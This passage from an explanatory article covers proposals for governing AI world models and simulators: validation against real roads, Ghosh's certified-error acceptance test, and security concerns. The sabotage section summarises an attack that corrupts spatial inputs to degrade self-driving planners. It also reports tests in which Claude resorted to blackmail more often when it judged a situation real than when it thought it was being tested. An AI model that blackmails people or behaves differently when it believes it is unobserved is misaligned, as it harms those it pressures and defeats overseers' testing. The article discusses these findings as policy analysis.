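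Inspection would catch some faults more easily than others. An agency could easily discover that a vendor had never tested its shuttle in rain, but it would need measurements from real wet roads to discover that the simulated rain was too easy to drive in.

The third proposal, shared data, could help with this. Zhang and colleagues worry that a few large firms will control the scarce recordings of robots and vehicles that include the commands given to the machines, because collecting them requires operating physical machines. They want the National AI Research Resource, a US programme led by the National Science Foundation, to build public collections of such recordings and simulation environments that anyone can use. They propose this mainly to widen access for start-ups and universities, but independent evaluators need the same recordings to find where a simulator differs from reality.

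They also want each machine to keep a time-stamped record of what it perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. After the crash on the bend, such a record could show that the car had predicted a stopping distance of 29 metres. This requirement would be harder to meet for a robot policy that turns images directly into commands, because it may have no inferred state to record.

Privacy, however, is a reason to collect less data. Data-protection rules usually require companies to collect only what they need, but developers of a simulator often don't know what they need until they have built it. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the principle in stages. Once developers have validated the simulator, they would keep raw sensor data only for validation and delete the rest. But a fault nobody has thought of may show up only in recordings that seemed unnecessary.

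The brief discloses that Stanford HAI has received money from several companies it mentions, including NVIDIA and Google, and that Li was running World Labs. Public spending on simulation could bring such companies customers. But the proposals on field tests and access to proprietary simulators would cost them money and make them give up some secrecy, so the brief as a whole doesn't seem written to benefit them.

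### Rules for a type of model or for its use

In the August interview, Li said that the three categories matter for policy "because the governance requirements are very different depending on what the system actually does". In the brief, published a week earlier, Zhang and colleagues warn that capability thresholds set for each category "are easily gamed or outgrown", and that safeguards must therefore depend on where and how someone deploys a system.

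A company could game such a threshold. Suppose the law imposed strict tests on simulators and light ones on renderers. A developer could have its model output video instead of the positions of objects, then use a separate program to extract the positions from the video. The product would do the same job under the lighter rules. The categories also would not work for a model that renders, simulates or plans on request, because it belongs to all three.

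Even an honest classification would be a poor guide to which systems need safety approval. Google's Genie 3 and the driving simulator that Waymo built on it could both count as renderers, but only Waymo's system can affect whether a car is safe. The physics engine in a video game is a simulator, but it doesn't need safety approval.

Li's remark and the brief are compatible if the use determines how strict the tests are and the category helps determine what to test. Zhang and colleagues come close to this when they say that people can judge a renderer for concept art by how its output looks, a simulator for infrastructure planning needs correct geometry and physics, and a planner in a robot needs repeated trials in varied real conditions. Each example combines a category with a use. Li's wording in the interview is looser, and an official who read only the interview could reasonably conclude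 that the law should have a separate chapter for each of the three types.

Basing safeguards on deployment also has a weakness. If 50 companies train robots in the same flawed model, each may have to find the fault in its own review, and may lack the access to do so. It would make sense to require the model's developer to at least state what the model has been tested for and where it is known to fail.

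### Ghosh's acceptance test

Rajat Ghosh, the independent researcher who wrote *Reduced-Order Models*, thinks the most important factor for approval is a model's ability to detect when it is wrong, which Li's division leaves out. He focuses on power networks, chemical plants and other systems where one bad action can do irreversible damage. Their operators often rely on crude rules with wide safety margins. Ghosh considers this rational because they know how badly a crude rule can go wrong, whereas an accurate model might fail without warning.

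He proposes an acceptance test. For every action a model suggests, it must either predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or signal that it can't. Suppose the air in a data centre must stay below 30 degrees. A model predicts 28 degrees for one cooling setting, with a guaranteed error of at most 1 degree, and 27 degrees for another, with an error of up to 5. The controller can use the first setting, because the air won't get hotter than 29 degrees. It has to reject the second, even though the predicted temperature is lower, because the air could reach 32.

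A model can pass this test without being accurate everywhere, as long as it identifies where it is inaccurate. Ghosh would like benchmarks to work the same way, so that a model that reports its limits could rank above a more accurate one that fails without warning.

### Error bounds from older engineering

Ghosh argues that engineers built models of this kind well before the current interest in world models. His main example is a system from the early 2010s that controlled the cooling of a research data centre. It used a reduced-order model, which replaces a slow, detailed simulation with a few numbers. In simplified form, the model writes the temperature at place x and time t as

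T(x, t) ≈ T₀(x) + a₁(t)φ₁(x) + … + aᵣ(t)φᵣ(x)

T₀ is the average temperature at that place. Each φ is a fixed pattern, such as one side of the room being warmer than the other, and each a is a number giving the strength of that pattern at the time. The engineers derived the patterns from measured temperatures, and ten or fewer were enough to summarise about 100 measurement points. The system worked in a loop:

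1. It converted the latest sensor readings into the pattern strengths.
2. It predicted how those strengths would change under different air-conditioning settings and heat loads.
3. Before using a prediction, it calculated a limit on the error from how far the conditions were from those in its data.
4. It chose a setting, applied it and checked again.

The error limit was a few per cent within the range of conditions the model had data for. Outside that range, it rose to about 10 per cent, with larger errors possible in some places, and the model limited its forecasts to tens of seconds. Ghosh reports that the system cut cooling energy by tens of per cent compared with conservative fixed settings.

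Ghosh acknowledges the model's limits. Fixed patterns work quite well for describing a room that warms and cools as a whole, but they need many more terms to follow a pocket of hot air drifting across it. The engineers had to calibrate the model for that one building, and nobody showed that it would work in another. A forecast of tens of seconds is long enough to adjust an air conditioner but too short for most planning. Ghosh helped develop the system, and his paper's references to the original studies are incomplete, so readers can't easily check the figures.

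The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. The error limit accounts for the air-conditioning setting and the heat load. If someone left a box in front of a vent, the airflow would change but neither of those numbers would, and the limit might no longer hold. The wet-road problem could return in the same way, because a certificate calculated in a simulation with the wrong friction would also be wrong. An important reason to trust the data-centre model is therefore that its patterns were derived from real measurements.

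Ghosh considers conformal prediction the most promising method for learned models. It uses a model's past errors to set a limit that the next error will stay within, with a stated probability. If engineers have measured a model's error in 99 real stops, they can rank the errors and take the 95th smallest, say 3 metres. The next error then has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than 3 metres, provided the next stop is drawn from the same mix of conditions. If all 99 stops were on dry roads, the guarantee doesn't cover rain. Ghosh points out that the method is weakest when conditions change, which is when operators need it most.

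Ghosh also suggests that a learned model could propose actions while a simpler, verified model checks them. On the bend, the simple model could be the braking formula with a pessimistic friction coefficient of 0.3. It would reject any speed above about 52 km/h, including the 72 km/h that the car had learned. The car would therefore drive slowly even on dry days, and the formula would protect only against dangers that someone had thought to include. This seems the most practical of his proposals, because it doesn't require anyone to prove how a large neural network will behave.

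Ghosh doesn't claim that his objection refutes Li's division, and a simulator could in principle output an error limit along with its state. The Stanford brief partly supports his view by recommending tests of whether a system fails safely in rare conditions. But Ghosh's test requires a system to recognise unfamiliar situations, and one that has failed safely in past tests may still be unable to recognise the next one.

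### Sabotage, drones and weapons

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, also published a report in July, *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026). It divides world models into generative models, which predict images, and non-generative ones, such as LeCun's JEPA. This division suits one of Tran's concerns better than Li's division does, because people can't read a JEPA's predictions, so a fault may become visible only when a machine acts on them.

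Tran shares the Stanford authors' concern about whether learned environments are valid and identifies a gap in the rules. US Defense Department Manual 5000.101 governs how AI-enabled and autonomous military systems are tested, including how they cope with an adversary, but it doesn't cover whether the simulated world in which a system trained was trustworthy.

She also considers what happens if someone introduces the error on purpose. In February 2026, researchers published an attack on generative world models for self-driving cars. They could add or remove vehicles or shift lanes by altering the spatial data a model receives, while the video still looked normal. Evaluators judged the targeted attack successful in up to 55 per cent of cases. When the researchers used the corrupted videos as training data, planning performance fell by about 20 per cent. An attacker could therefore make a vehicle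 plan worse without touching it. Comparing the simulation with real roads would help against sabotage as well as accidental errors, but an attacker can choose a rare situation that evaluators are unlikely to check.

Tran's argument about weapons is harder to assess. She thinks a general world model could let less capable states develop advanced weapons quickly by reducing their dependence on test sites and decades of data. But she also warns that what a system learns in simulation may not transfer to reality, and accepts that states would still need physical tests. A state with little test data would struggle to check its model's predictions about a hypersonic missile. Her case about drones is stronger. A drone that could build a picture of its surroundings from its own sensors would depend less on GPS, which both sides in Ukraine have to expect to lose to jamming. An army might also accept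 a drone that fails one time in five, a failure rate no city would accept in a self-driving taxi.

Tran also warns, drawing on tests of language models, that an agent with a better model of reality might be better at recognising a simulation. When Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated settings, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of cases where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent where it thought it was being tested. Those tests involved text, and nobody has shown the same behaviour in a robot. If robots did behave this way, that would be another reason to require trials in the real world.

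Both reports point out that American export controls focus on chips and computing power, although an advantage in world models may also depend on data from factories and robots, which China is collecting on a large scale. Tran expects regulation to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability after deployment, because some faults won't appear in tests. The Stanford report also calls for monitoring, but gives more weight to developing better tests first.

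### What governments had done by December

There is little sign that any government had adopted the brief's proposals by early December 2026, but regulators of self-driving cars were working on the same question before the brief appeared. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A late proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also have required them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This requirement is close to the one that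 would help the 50 companies sharing one flawed model.

The European Union already had a regulation on automated driving, available on EUR-Lex, with criteria for assessing results from virtual tests. China is preparing mandatory national standards that build on the UN rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Simulation validity is therefore a less new question for cars than the brief implies. Assessors applying these rules would catch the wet-road fault if they compared simulated stops with real ones in the rain. The rules don't cover household robots or the emergency-planning tools that Zhang and colleagues describe.

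A workshop in May discussed virtual testing in vehicle rules more widely, and France presented the feedback to the UN forum. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility among the points regulators still needed to agree on. In practice, the brief's main question is how wrong a simulation may be before its results stop counting.

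In the United States, most of the activity concerned industrial competition. In February, House members introduced a measure to create a commission on American leadership in robotics (Nextgov, *US needs to flesh out strategy to counter China’s robotics advances*, 2026). In late October, President Trump declared that robot imports threatened national security and ordered talks, with tariffs possible after 180 days (Stan, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*, 2026). Tariffs may change which robots Americans buy, but they won't show whether the simulations used to train those robots were sound. NIST, which the Stanford authors want to lead the work on measurement, had published draft guidance on AI benchmarks by early February, but that guidance covers language models (Smith, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, 2026).
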